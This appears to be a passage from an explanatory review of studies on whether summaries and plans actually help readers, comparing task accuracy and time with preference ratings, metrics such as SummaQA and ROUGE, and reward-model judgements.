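In *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) tested how useful summaries are for three tasks. Graduate students answered four questions about a news article, assigned topic labels to an article, or judged how similar two articles were. Each student saw only one version of a given source: the original, a human-written summary or one of eight machine summaries. The table gives accuracy and average time, with the eight machine systems averaged together.

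| Task | Full article | Human-written summary | Machine summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the article (token F1) | 0.68, 212 s | 0.37, 83 s | 0.32, 89 s |
| Topic labels (F1) | 0.90, 73 s | 0.92, 34 s | 0.89, 29 s |
| Similarity (correlation with correct scores) | 0.62, 38 s | 0.71, 20 s | 0.59, 22 s |

People finished every task much faster with summaries than with full articles. Their accuracy fell by about half on detailed questions and hardly at all on topic labels. They judged similarity more accurately with human-written summaries than with full articles. Pu and colleagues suggest that the extra detail in an article can interfere with an overall judgement.

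A system that was good for one task wasn't necessarily good for another. GPT-3's summaries ranked second for labelling but second to last for answering questions, because they described events in general terms and often left out details. Across the systems, scores on the question and labelling tasks were nearly unrelated, with correlations between −0.2 and 0.2.

The study included SummaQA, the question-based metric that Scialom and colleagues had used as a reward. Its scores correlated at 0.89 with people's F1 on questions about the article, but at 0.30 with their labelling scores and 0.35 with their similarity judgements, so a reward like this might improve summaries for people who want specific facts and do little for people sorting articles. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, followed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.91, 0.56 and 0.40, so the study gives no reason to prefer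 question-based metrics to word overlap.

These correlations are based on only eight systems. The machine systems' labelling scores fell between 0.88 and 0.91, so there was little difference for the metrics to predict. None of the systems had been trained on a reader's answers, and a metric that ranks such systems well may stop doing so once a summarizer is trained on it.

### Do people know which text helps them?

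Asking people which summary they prefer is cheaper than timing them at a task, so developers often use preferences to measure usefulness. Recent evidence on whether preferences reflect usefulness is mixed. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and Leroy, 2025), readers gave machine-written and human-written summaries of health research similar ratings but understood the human-written ones better.

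In *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people without medical training read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews and then three that a language model had adapted to each reader. They scored higher on comprehension questions about the adapted summaries and also rated those summaries higher. But before reading each adapted summary, they had asked a chatbot at least three questions about the research, so they may have learned some of the answers to the comprehension questions from it. Everyone also read the expert summaries first, so practice could have contributed.

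The largest direct comparison used plans rather than summaries. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) gave 126 people step-by-step plans for answering 300 mathematics and trivia questions. People first chose which of two plans they expected to help more, then received one at random. A plan counted as more helpful if people using it answered more accurately and quickly, after allowing for differences in skill. The table shows how often other signals identified the more helpful plan in a pair. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

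| Signal | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that most people preferred | 52% | 56% |
| Plan that GPT-4o judged more helpful | 59% | 56% |
| Six reward models trained to score responses | 51–60% | 51–53% |
| Plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57% | 63% |

People did about equally well with the plans they had chosen and the ones they had rejected, so differences in personal taste don't explain the result. They tended to prefer shorter plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. In one case, they preferred a plan to find a director's "biggest box office hit" over one to find his "major films". The first phrase led five of them to an irrelevant page, and accuracy was 67% with the preferred plan and 100% with the other.

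The last row is the most relevant to rewards from model readers. An agent's success predicted which plan was more helpful better than people's preferences did, but still poorly. The figures probably understate how well any signal could do, because people used each plan only about seven times on average. When two plans are nearly equal, chance determines which one is labeled more helpful, so even a perfect predictor would often disagree with the label.
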